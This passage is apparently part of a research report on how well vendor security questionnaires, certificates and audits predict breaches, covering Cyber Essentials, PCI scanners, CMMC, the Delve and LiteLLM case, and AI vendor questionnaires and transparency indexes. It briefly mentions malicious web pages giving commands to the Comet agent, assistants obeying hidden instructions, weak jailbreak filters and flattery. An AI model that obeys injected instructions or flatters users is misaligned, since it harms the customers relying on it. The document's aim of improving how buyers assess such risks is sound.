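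The government's case that Cyber Essentials works relies heavily on insurance claims. The National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to make a claim. A year later the figure was 80%, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By late 2024 it was 92%, according to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, written for the NCSC. The scheme's five controls stayed the same throughout, so the rise probably reflects changes in the data, such as a small number of claims that varies from year to year. None of the three documents gives the number of claims.

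DSIT explains in one sentence that the 80% figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that have the same insurance policy. The 92% figure comes from the insurer that provides free cover with the certificate. Organisations qualify for this cover, worth up to £25,000, if they have certified their whole business in the UK and their turnover is below £20 million.

This makes the gap hard to interpret. The uncertified organisations presumably bought their policies, and people who buy insurance often have a reason to expect trouble and are likely to remember that they're covered. A firm that received £25,000 of cover with its certificate may forget about it or claim on a larger policy instead. Some certificate holders told DSIT's researchers that they already had more cover elsewhere. These differences could lead to fewer claims on the free policy even if both groups were attacked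 equally, and neither DSIT nor the NCSC says that the insurer adjusted for them.

Certified organisations may also have been more careful to begin with. Many told DSIT that they would probably have adopted the controls without the scheme. This matters for judging whether certification makes firms safer, but much less for a buyer who only wants to identify safe vendors, because a certificate that careful firms choose to get is a useful signal even if getting it doesn't change them.

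A certificate is weaker evidence of good security once buyers require it, because careless vendors that want the contract will apply too. Among the certificate holders that DSIT surveyed, 35% already gave a contract requirement as their main reason for first getting certified, while 16% named better security. Few applicants will fail, as the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* brochure gives a failure rate of 1.1%. The standard may still be useful, since applicants can fix problems before they apply, but the certificate does little to distinguish one applicant from another.

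DSIT's evaluation could have provided better evidence. Its researchers surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had one. They chose not to compare how often the two groups suffered successful attacks, reasoning that attacks may be rare and that organisations are reluctant to disclose them. The two groups gave similar answers to questions about attitudes. For example, 96% of the first group and 94% of the second agreed that their whole organisation took cyber security seriously, so a buyer would learn almost nothing from a vendor's answer to that question.

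The evaluation also cites an estimate by Such and colleagues that the five controls deal with 99% of software flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour examine a version of this research that gives 98.5%. Such and colleagues imagined four firms, picked 200 known flaws at random and worked out which ones the controls would have dealt with. They assumed that the firms installed updates promptly, which real firms often fail to do. Real attackers also choose flaws that suit them, rather than picking at random. The result shows that the controls are sensible, but not how many attacks a certified firm will avoid.

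There is less evidence about ISO 27001. Gandal and colleagues report that a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators found the standard had mixed effects on their technical security. Of the 53 organisations in DSIT's survey that had ISO 27001 but had never had Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The group is small, but the result is unsurprising because the certificate covers a company's management system.

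A badly checked certificate can even attract untrustworthy applicants. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) studied seals that websites displayed to show they respected visitors' privacy. It checked sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, against ratings from a service that tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and sites that visitors had reason to distrust had the most to gain from it. A rival seal with stricter checks did not show the same pattern. Cyber Essentials has stricter requirements than TRUSTe did, and nothing suggests that its holders are worse than average. But Edelman's result means buyers can't assume that a weak certificate is better than none.

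### Measuring security from outside

Researchers can also assess a company's security without asking it, by examining the parts of its network that are visible from the internet. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu and colleagues (2015) collected signs of poor management, such as misconfigured servers, and records of spam and other malicious traffic coming from each organisation's network. They trained a statistical model on this data to predict which organisations would later appear in public reports of security incidents. The model predicted well, although it used measures of a kind that Gandal and colleagues call crude. It flagged about 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident and about 10% of those that did not.

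That is a likelihood ratio of 9, probably far higher than a yes on a questionnaire would give. The model still produces many false alarms when breaches are rare. If 2% of organisations report an incident in a given year, only about 16% of those the model flags will report one. Because many victims never disclose an incident, the model may also have partly learned to predict whether a breach becomes public rather than whether one occurs.

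*Risky Business* (2019) explicitly presents outside measurement as an answer to the weaknesses of questionnaires and audits. It compares organisations of similar size and type, and finds that the importance of each warning sign differs between types of organisation. Companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard now sell security ratings based on outside measurements. Woods and Seymour describe studies in which Marsh compared data from two of these ratings companies with insurance claims. In both comparisons, how quickly a company installed updates was the second-best predictor of claims. Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' networks, found that customers running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to claim.

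A scan records whether a company has installed an update, while a form usually records whether it has a policy of doing so. The vendor also can't improve a scan's result by describing itself generously. But scans miss most of what happens inside a company, including who has administrator rights, whether staff receive training and whether anyone reads the security alerts. Woods and Seymour describe the choice as between good data about part of a network and poor data about all of it. Scans cover the part that an outside attacker sees first, which may be why they predict breaches so well.

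Much of a company's risk comes from its size. In a study of web-hosting companies that Woods and Seymour cite, the number of internet addresses and websites a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of additional measures of security explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also found that revenue was the best predictor of claims. A buyer that already knows a vendor's size may therefore learn less from any security score, whether from a form or a scan, than the headline figures suggest.

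*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022), a study from MIT, used machine learning to predict which companies would have data breaches. Information about a company's supply chain improved the predictions, particularly how many connections it had to suppliers and to its suppliers' suppliers, and how secure those suppliers were overall. This supports the assumption behind vendor reviews that a supplier's security matters to its customers. But the study did not examine whether customers could have learned of their suppliers' weaknesses by sending them questionnaires.

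### How well a control is run

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared real organisations' security controls with what later happened to those organisations. They extracted 128 results. The two most consistent predictors were how much of its network an organisation left exposed to attackers and how quickly it installed updates. Both are matters of degree, and Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control.

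Microsoft found that two-factor login cut the risk of someone breaking into an individual account by 99%, but of the 11 controls in Marsh's 2023 study, it had the weakest link with insurance claims. Organisations may roll it out unevenly, so that attackers find the accounts without it, or Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers than the average Microsoft user does. In either case, a buyer can't assume that a company that says it uses two-factor login gets the 99% reduction found for a single account.

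A yes on a questionnaire can also indicate how well an organisation is run. In one study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with two-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of victims without it. Two-factor login doesn't help restore stolen or locked files, but Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations that use it tend to be better run in general, and so recover more easily. Buyers who send long questionnaires hope to detect problems indirectly in this way. The difference is modest, and it shrinks as the control becomes universal.

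The studies in the review define controls differently, few were designed to establish cause and effect, and many came from companies that don't publish their full methods. Researchers have also tended to study what scans can measure rather than the internal controls that only a questionnaire or an audit can reach. Woods and Seymour therefore warn against treating a lack of evidence for a control as evidence that it doesn't work.

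### From a firm's own breaches to its vendors'

Nearly all of these studies compare an organisation's controls with its own breaches, but a buyer needs to know whether vendors' answers to a customer predict which vendors will later have a breach that harms that customer. There appears to be no published study that compares completed vendor questionnaires with the vendors' later breaches. The Israeli survey and the brokers' figures are the closest substitutes. However, vendors trying to win a sale may be less frank than the firms in those sources, which were answering a government or seeking insurance, and an insurer can refuse to pay after a false answer.

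Some evidence exists on buyers that require or favour certificates. DSIT asked certificate holders whether they had noticed fewer incidents since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risk. Only 8% had, while 35% had not and 57% found it too difficult to say. DSIT attributes this to the difficulty of defining and counting incidents, which seems right but incomplete. A buyer with a few dozen suppliers might see no serious supplier breach for years, with or without certificates. Many of those surveyed also made little use of the scheme with suppliers, since only about 16% required them to hold the certificate. The 8% figure is therefore little evidence that such requirements work, though it doesn't show that they fail.

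On the day DSIT published the evaluation, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, nevertheless said in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations requiring their suppliers to hold the certificate "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". She gave no figures to support this.

The best single case is St James's Place, a large British pensions company that asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Its head of cyber security told the NCSC that security incidents had since fallen by around 80%. There was no comparison group, and the company may also have made other improvements. Even if the certificate caused the whole fall, this would be better evidence for testing vendors than for sending them questions, because the Plus certificate requires an assessor to test the applicant's systems.

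A proper study would be feasible because large buyers keep years of completed forms and their contracts usually require vendors to report breaches. Several buyers would have to pool their records to get enough breaches, and to track the vendors they rejected as well as those they hired. Records of model-level failures, however, are mostly missing. Woods and Seymour note that much academic research on breaches depends on laws that force companies to disclose them, and those laws don't cover bad advice from an AI assistant.

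## Audits and cases: were the attestations true?

The statistical studies mostly accepted organisations' answers without checking them. If a firm said it had two-factor login, the researchers counted it as having it. Checking whether such answers and certificates are accurate requires comparing them with the systems they describe. Researchers have done this for online shops that take card payments, and government assessors do it for some American defence contractors. Otherwise the comparison tends to happen after an attack or a leak.

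### Certifying a shop full of faults

Any business that takes card payments has to meet the payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS. Every quarter, an online shop shows its bank that it complies by submitting a questionnaire it fills in itself and a certificate from a scanner, an automated service that probes its website from outside. An auditor may also have to visit, but only if the business handles more than a million transactions a year.

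Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building a fake shop with 35 security faults. A scanner could in principle find 29 from outside, and the industry's rules require shops to fix 26 of those 29. The researchers signed up with six scanning services, four of them on the industry's approved list. After the first scan, they fixed only the faults the service insisted on, ran the scan again to get the certificate, and counted the faults that were left.

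All six services certified the shop while it still had serious faults.

| Price of the service | On the approved list | Faults detected (of 29) | Faults left when certified | Left although detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two services, same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
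| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Even the best service left in place seven faults that the rules require shops to fix. No service noticed that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, or that an attacker could run database commands through its login pages. Such faults are hard to find from outside, but the services also passed the shop despite faults they had found. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, and only two required the researchers to close it.

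Price was a poor guide to quality, since the most expensive service left more faults in place than the cheapest approved one. A shop would struggle to learn this before buying, because some services forbid customers to publish test results. It may also not want to know. Shops choose and pay their scanners, so a strict scanner may lose customers to a lenient one. The industry's council tries to counter this by testing scanners on its own faulty website before approving them, and by changing the faults so that scanners can't learn them. The four approved services had presumably passed that test.

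Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using a tool whose 17 checks would not disrupt a working shop. They found that 86% had at least one fault for which they should have lost their certificate, and 43% had two or more. When the researchers reviewed the results for 100 of the sites by hand, they found one false alarm, which suggests the tool was accurate.

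The 86% depends heavily on one fault, which 63% of the sites had. These sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. Criminals can use this fault to steal card numbers, but only if they first alter a script. More immediately dangerous faults, such as sending sensitive information unencrypted (14% of sites), were rarer. The researchers also did not see the sites' certificates. They assumed that the sites had passed a scan because banks require one. Some sites may never have had a valid certificate, in which case their banks had failed to check.

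The questionnaire covers much that a scanner can't detect, such as whether a shop stores card numbers in readable form. Its longest version for shops has 340 questions, and a scanner could check the answers to only 31. By the researchers' count, 271 of the others concern company policies or what the shop's software can do, and no outsider can check those answers automatically. A bank that does not send an auditor therefore has to trust the shop on more than 90% of the questions. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely, though a card company may fine a shop if a breach reveals that it had broken the rules.

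The same experiment would work on organisations that certify AI products. A researcher could submit an assistant known to obey hidden instructions and see whether it gets the certificate.

### Defence contractors who score themselves

American defence contractors that handle sensitive government information have to meet 110 security requirements. They score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database. The US Department of Defense (DoD) also assesses some contractors itself. DoD's *NIST Requirement Notice* sets out three levels of assessment, each with a different level of confidence. According to SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, a contractor's own score gets "low" confidence. An assessment gets "high" confidence only if government staff examine the controls and have them demonstrated,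 on site or by video. SaltyCloud also says that self-reported and audited scores can differ significantly.

MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor, had a positive score on file with the government while its own records showed a score of −142. According to Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, the company did not correct the entry until three months after the Justice Department sent it a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle, in one of seven cybersecurity settlements the department announced in 2025. A shop that misleads its bank on the card industry's questionnaire faces no comparable penalty. Yet even the threat of such a penalty did not lead MORSE to correct its score promptly, and a buyer who checked the government database in the meantime would have seen a positive score.

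The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that dates from 2019, was meant to make the US government rely less on contractors' word. Its first phase lets the Pentagon require self-assessments. The second would have required many contractors to be assessed by independent firms from 10 November 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*), but the Pentagon suspended it in July 2026. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) gives cost as the main reason, citing government research that suggested the rules would drive many businesses out of defence work.

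The department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). More than half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because the responses came from contractors affected by the programme. During the pause, the department relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address its problems.

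The department objected to outside assessments mainly because of what they cost small companies, so the pause isn't evidence that they were inaccurate. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants the programme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. During the pause, many contractors that were due for an outside assessment can continue to score themselves, the method the department trusts least.

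### Delve and its client LiteLLM

A SOC 2 report should be worth more than a vendor's own answers because an independent accounting firm writes it. In March 2026 a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, of undermining that independence. Writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, a post on Substack, they said they had become suspicious because they had to do little more than adopt and sign template documents to become "compliant".

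Delve's accusers alleged that the company had made up evidence for its clients and, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) puts it, sent those clients to audit firms that "rubber-stamped" the reports. Their main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports their claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical.

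Delve denies this. It says that it does not carry out audits, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Infinity Compliance describes the leaked reports as drafts, which matters because Delve says auditors do their work before a report becomes final. Delve also offered its customers free re-audits and security tests. As of 4 April 2026, according to Analytics Drift, neither regulators nor the accountants' institute that runs SOC 2 had taken formal action on the accusations.

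The similarity of the reports is suggestive but not conclusive, because SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording and companies that use the same compliance software may well have similar controls. But the description of each company and the results of the auditor's tests should differ. If those were also the same for every client, a report would carry no information about the company it covered, and its likelihood ratio would be 1. The pattern became visible only to people who had hundreds of reports. A customer of one of these companies could hardly have noticed it, because the customer would have received a single report and had nothing to compare it with.

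A few days after the accusations appeared, hackers attacked LiteLLM, a Delve client that makes free software for connecting applications to more than 100 AI models. The start-up that sells the insurer its assistant might well use this software to reach the upstream model. LiteLLM stated on its website that it had SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification, which it had obtained through Delve, according to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). On 24 March the attackers published two poisoned versions of the software, designed to steal passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, TechInformed reports, but people were downloading LiteLLM more than three million times a day. Mercor, an AI company whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

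LiteLLM traced the breach to Trivy, another company's security scanner, which attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM also acknowledged three weaknesses that made the damage worse: it ran its release process in a shared environment, stored long-lived release passwords there, and had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. A thorough auditor might have objected to these practices, but a company can have an honest audit and still be breached through a supplier. The attack is therefore weak evidence of whether Delve's reports were genuine.

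LiteLLM has since said that it will seek new certificates using independent auditors and help from Vanta, which competes with Delve and published Lee's criticism of questionnaires. IANS warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal consequences, so the insurer could not assume that collecting a SOC 2 report had protected it.

### A certified retailer and an insured manufacturer

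The American retailer Target was officially compliant with the payment card standard when thieves took the details of 40 million cards in 2013, and nobody accused it of fabricating anything. Its chief executive said it had been certified that September, about two months before the theft began. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the loss to insecure practices inside Target's network.

Target's certificate may have been wrong from the start, or the company's practices may have slipped after the assessors left. The certificate may also have been accurate but irrelevant to the failure. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in 2014 that Target's security software had given several automatic warnings, and that the company appeared not to have acted on them. An assessor can confirm that a company has such software and that somebody is assigned to read its alerts, but it is much harder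 to certify that this person will recognise the important alert during the busiest shopping weeks of the year.

The dispute between the insurer Travelers and International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, was about a false answer on an application for cyberattack insurance. The manufacturer had stated that it used two-factor login for administrators' accounts. In May 2022, soon after the policy began, it suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers investigated and, according to the lawsuit it filed that July, found that two-factor login protected only the company's firewall. It asked the court to cancel the policy, and the two sides agreed to do so in August, so no court decided whether the manufacturer had lied or had misunderstood the question.

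Questionnaires should work better for two-factor login than for almost any other subject, and the manufacturer could lose its policy over a false answer. Its answer was still wrong, and Travelers found out only when a claim came in. Seeing a few screenshots before issuing the policy would probably have prompted Travelers to ask more questions. The manufacturer's partial use of two-factor login also fits Marsh's finding that it helps only when a company uses it everywhere that matters.

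A software buyer that discovers a vendor's false answer after a breach is in a worse position than Travelers was. An insurer can avoid paying for the loss by canceling the policy, but the buyer has already suffered the harm and has to recover what it can through the contract.

### How common are false attestations?

These cases became public because something went wrong. A company that was never breached gives reporters nothing to write about, whether or not it obtained its certificate honestly. Suppose 10,000 companies hold a certificate and five of them suffer famous breaches. The five news stories could be the same whether 1% of the certificates were false or 60%. Cases can show that a certified company can be breached and that a signed answer can be untrue, but not how often either happens. The settlements with defence contractors have the same limit, because they cover only companies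 that the government caught.

The scan of 1,203 shops is more useful here because the researchers did not choose the shops for having been breached. It gives a rate, though only for faults visible from outside, under one standard, in 2019. It had no comparison group of shops exempt from the standard, so certified shops might have been considerably safer than exempt shops would have been, even if most certified shops broke at least one rule.

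People who review questionnaires see ordinary vendors as well as notorious ones, so their opinions might help fill the gap. In 2020 RiskRecon, which sells security ratings based on outside measurements, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, published a survey of about 150 professionals who manage supplier risk. Only about 14% were highly confident that vendors met the security requirements they claimed to meet. Lee quotes a figure of 34% for such professionals who believe what vendors write, but it probably comes from the same survey, so the two numbers should not count as separate evidence.

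More recent surveys have asked the people who fill in the forms. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, that came out in the same week of August 2026. As the headline suggests, defence contractors had become more confident that they met the requirements, but their ability to prove it had not kept up. A contractor that has never gathered the evidence may sincerely believe it complies, so it could give a false answer without being dishonest.

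All of these companies profit from doubts about self-assessment. RiskRecon sells an alternative to questionnaires, and the other two sell products or services that help contractors comply. The surveys also measure opinion. An analyst may distrust vendors because she has caught many of them in false answers, or because she has never had time to check one. The 14% figure is the share of analysts who are highly confident, so it doesn't show how many answers are true. Even if 95% of answers were true, a form with 200 questions would contain about ten false ones, and a sensible analyst would hesitate to say she was highly confident in it.

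## What AI questionnaires ask and what vendors answer

Even a truthful answer is of little use if the insurer asked about the wrong thing. The insurer can ask whether the vendor has a policy, such as a rule that staff must test every new version, or whether it carries out a process, such as testing the version now on sale. Answers to both questions describe the company. The insurer learns about the product only by asking for a measured result, such as how many of those tests the assistant failed.

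### Policies, processes and results

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) checks whether a vendor complies with the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for companies that build or use AI. The Alliance gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as an example question. The form also has a section for justifying answers and providing evidence, where a vendor could include good test results.

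The questions follow the controls, so the wording of a control shows what a vendor's "yes" means. Of the first 17 controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which cover audits and application security, three call for written policies or requirements, 14 call for a process or safeguard, and none calls for a measured result. These 17 are a small part of the AI Controls Matrix, though five of them bear directly on how a model behaves. An earlier version of the matrix had 243 controls, including a separate group on model security, according to Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*.

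| Subject of the control | What the vendor must do | What could still be true after an honest yes |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Define and use technical and operational metrics | The metrics show frequent failures |
| Testing | Have a testing strategy, with criteria for accepting new versions | The criteria are lenient |
| Input | Check, filter or block hostile input, as its policies require | The filter misses most jailbreaks |
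| Output | Check, filter or block unwanted output, as its policies require | The policies overlook some kinds of harmful answer |
| Agents | Set security boundaries for agents | The assistant can delete claims without approval |

None of the five controls requires a failure rate or mentions sycophancy. The output control comes closest, since it covers "unwanted behaviour according to organisational policies". But a start-up whose policies don't mention flattery could truthfully claim to comply even if its assistant tells customers what they want to hear.

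An auditor who follows the Alliance's guidelines would learn more than the form shows. The guidelines tell auditors to confirm that a model's developer regularly does red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) and uses the findings to improve its filters. They also tell auditors to check that each model in a sample went through adversarial testing before release. Auditors would probably see failure rates as they do this. But the guidelines for these controls set no maximum failure rate, so a developer whose model often fails these tests could still satisfy an auditor that it tests and makes improvements.

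Many buyers will have only the vendor's own answers, because the first level of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI assurance scheme is a self-assessment, as its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains. One early entry in the Alliance's registry, *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), covers an AI product from OneShield, whose software handles insurance policies, claims and billing. An insurer could use the yes-or-no answers to compare OneShield's stated controls with another vendor's, but not to find out how often either product mishandles a claim.

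The SIG's AI section covers governance, model reliability, bias and transparency, according to State of AI, a website that advises vendors who receive these forms. Reliability is the closest of these to model-level failure, but a buyer asking about it may request an error rate or only a monitoring policy. The same site estimates that large buyers write their own forms with 20 to 40 AI questions, often adapted from the SIG and the AI-CAIQ. If so, many buyers who never use the standard forms directly will still inherit any weakness in their wording.

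Vendors can also adapt ready-made answers, such as the "expert answer" in Wolfia's *What AI risk assessments do you perform?* It covers which risks to assess, including misuse and bias, and when to assess them, and it recommends tracking them in a risk register. It includes no assessment results. Wolfia is probably right that the reviewer wants to know whether risk management is "a process or an improvisation". But a start-up that had found its assistant obeying hidden instructions could truthfully give the same answer as one that had found nothing wrong.

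### What 39 vendors told local governments

Some forms do ask for results. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. One is "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" More than 300 public bodies have used the form. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors wrote on it.

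The researchers collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. The products included chatbots for residents, tools for reviewing building permits and systems that detect objects in street images. Two researchers independently scored the answers on intended use, governance, training data and evaluation, using a scoring guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Scores ranged from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific, substantive information), and the two settled disagreements by discussion. The research team also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total.

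Vendors did best at explaining the intended use of their products, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. They did much worse on training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". On governance, some vendors left the field blank, gave links that didn't work, or wrote that their processes were still "in progress".

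Of the 39 forms, 21 reported no performance results. Of these, 18 named a metric, such as accuracy, but gave no number for it. An internal chatbot's vendor, for example, wrote that the product had shown "high accuracy" in internal tests. (Elsewhere the paper says 22 forms got the lowest score on evaluation, so either one form gave a result too vague to score higher or one of the figures is a mistake.) Another chatbot vendor earned a 2 by reporting a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, without explaining how it had tested. No vendor earned a 3 for performance metrics, which required giving methods and results, saying who did the testing, and explaining when and how the vendor re-tests.

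Even the forms with numbers were hard to use. Vendors typically described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not repeat a test or compare two vendors' scores. Some of the numbers did not measure accuracy. One vendor answered the question about performance by reporting that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which matters to a buyer but does not show whether the reports are true.

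A missing result is at most a weak warning, because so many vendors leave results out, even though those with bad results have more reason to. Suppose 20% of products fail the buyer's standard, and 70% of vendors with failing products give no result, compared with 50% of vendors with sound ones. Then 54% of forms would lack a result, about the share that Kuehnert and colleagues found. The likelihood ratio of a missing result would be 70% divided by 50%, or 1.4, which would raise the chance of failure only from 20% to about 26%.

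The actual ratio is unknown because the researchers scored how much vendors disclosed and did not test the products. The sample is also small and unusual. Vendors that join a coalition for responsible AI are probably more willing to disclose than most, but the coalition publishes their completed forms, which may make them more cautious than they would be in a private reply to a customer. An insurer that signed a confidentiality agreement might get fuller answers. Still, more than half of the vendors gave no performance figures even though the form plainly asked for them, so adding a question about results to the AI-CAIQ would not by itself produce many figures.

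### Why vendors leave out the numbers

Many vendors treat the FactSheet as an advertisement. The coalition's registry works as a searchable marketplace, and the form may be the first thing a city reads about a product. One vendor told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another wrote in its FactSheet that its product could "revolutionize government operations". Some officials encouraged this approach. A finance specialist in a city government said they did not care how a product worked, only how it solved the problem.

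Vendors also worry about who else will read their answers. American public-records laws can force governments to release documents, and one vendor warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Small firms without lawyers were especially cautious. Several vendors considered their prompts and methods for adapting a model to be trade secrets.

Other vendors told the researchers that they were unable, rather than unwilling, to answer. Those that build on an upstream model such as GPT-4 often don't know what data its developer used to train it. Some suggested adding standard entries for the most common upstream models, because "everyone is using GPT".

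Secrecy and reliance on an upstream model explain vague answers about training data better than they explain missing test results. A vendor can test its own product without knowing how the upstream company trained the model, and a competitor can't copy anything from a figure of 79.5%. The competitor's sales staff could quote the figure, though, and a customer who later suffers harm might use it in court. A vendor may also have no figure because it has never run a proper test. The FactSheet process doesn't require it to run one, since the coalition mainly reviews forms for completeness and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers.

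Many governments find it hard to interpret vendors' technical answers because they often lack the staff to do so. Officials told researchers that they rely instead on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as signs of a well-run vendor. No certificate of similar standing covers how a model behaves.

### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet's main value lies in starting a relationship between a vendor and a government. They do not conclude that it has failed or that vendors act in bad faith. Officials can use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. One vendor, for example, wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who reviews the outputs, how many they see, and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but useful answer because it "felt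 safe in the relationship with us" and did not expect a trap.

It is reasonable to ask open questions early, because the vendors disclosed more about intended use than about anything else. A city choosing between a chatbot and a permit-review tool needs that information first. A form can also give both sides a shared vocabulary before anyone spends money on a trial.

But the evidence that such conversations lead to better disclosure is thin. It comes from people describing their own experience, and the study did not check whether the vendor in any purchase eventually produced the missing results. Follow-up questions also take time and expertise, which the governments most dependent on the form tend to lack. An official who doesn't know that jailbreak rates depend on the number of tries won't think to ask for that number in a meeting either.

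The researchers advise the coalition not to award a quality mark based on the FactSheet alone, and advise governments not to rely on it for rigorous technical evaluation. They suggest combining it with independent audits, small pilots and tests of the system.

### What upstream developers disclose

Vendors that lack information about an upstream model could pass on whatever the model's developer has published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information they might disclose about their main model, from training data to safety tests. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was 41 out of 100.

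| What the developer disclosed about its main model | Developers (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| Tests of the model's risks, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the four that published risk tests at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish tests of ability because good results sell the model, while risk results could expose them to lawsuits. If that is right, the start-up and the company it rents from have the same reason not to disclose risk results.

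The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced 55 of the 100 items and made several others stricter. The index reports that only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, which is a clearer sign of declining interest. The scores describe models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and developers may have disclosed more or less about later models.

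IBM scored 95 and was the only developer whose risk tests outsiders could repeat, so commercial pressure doesn't make such disclosure impossible. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. This may be because business customers demand more information than consumers do, or because smaller developers use openness to compete with better-known ones. If the first explanation is right, a buyer like the insurer could get more information from vendors by asking for it.

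Buyers of agents get less information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues searched public documents on 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. They found no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

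The more freely an agent can act, the more a buyer needs tests of the agent itself. The AI Agent Index website reports that developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Perplexity had published none for Comet, a web browser that carries out tasks without stopping for approval. In 2025, security researchers found that malicious web pages could give Comet commands.

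Security documents were much easier to find. Of the 30 agents, 25 had documents claiming compliance with a standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. The number without published safety results was also 25, so at least 20 agents had security documents but no published safety results. A buyer who collected certificates for these 20 products would still have had no public evidence of how they behaved.

Safety information was missing most often for platforms that businesses use to build their own agents, which are probably the products most likely to receive a vendor questionnaire. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent. They found no information for 66% of the items they checked on these platforms, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The companies behind the platforms mostly define safety as compliance and data security, and often leave customers to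 set up safeguards.

Neither index tests products or covers what developers tell customers privately. Some of the missing results may exist in documents that a large buyer could obtain under a confidentiality agreement, but a small start-up or a town council without a negotiating team will often have only the public information. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent Staufer and colleagues substantive comments on their entries, so that index may also omit some public documents.

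### Rewriting the jailbreak question

The insurer can make a jailbreak question harder to answer without saying anything useful by adding one requirement at a time. The table shows how a start-up with a weak assistant might truthfully answer each version. The numbers are invented.

| The insurer's question | The start-up's truthful answer |
|---|---|
| Do you have a policy on jailbreaks? | Yes. |
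| Do you test for jailbreaks? | Yes, before each major release. |
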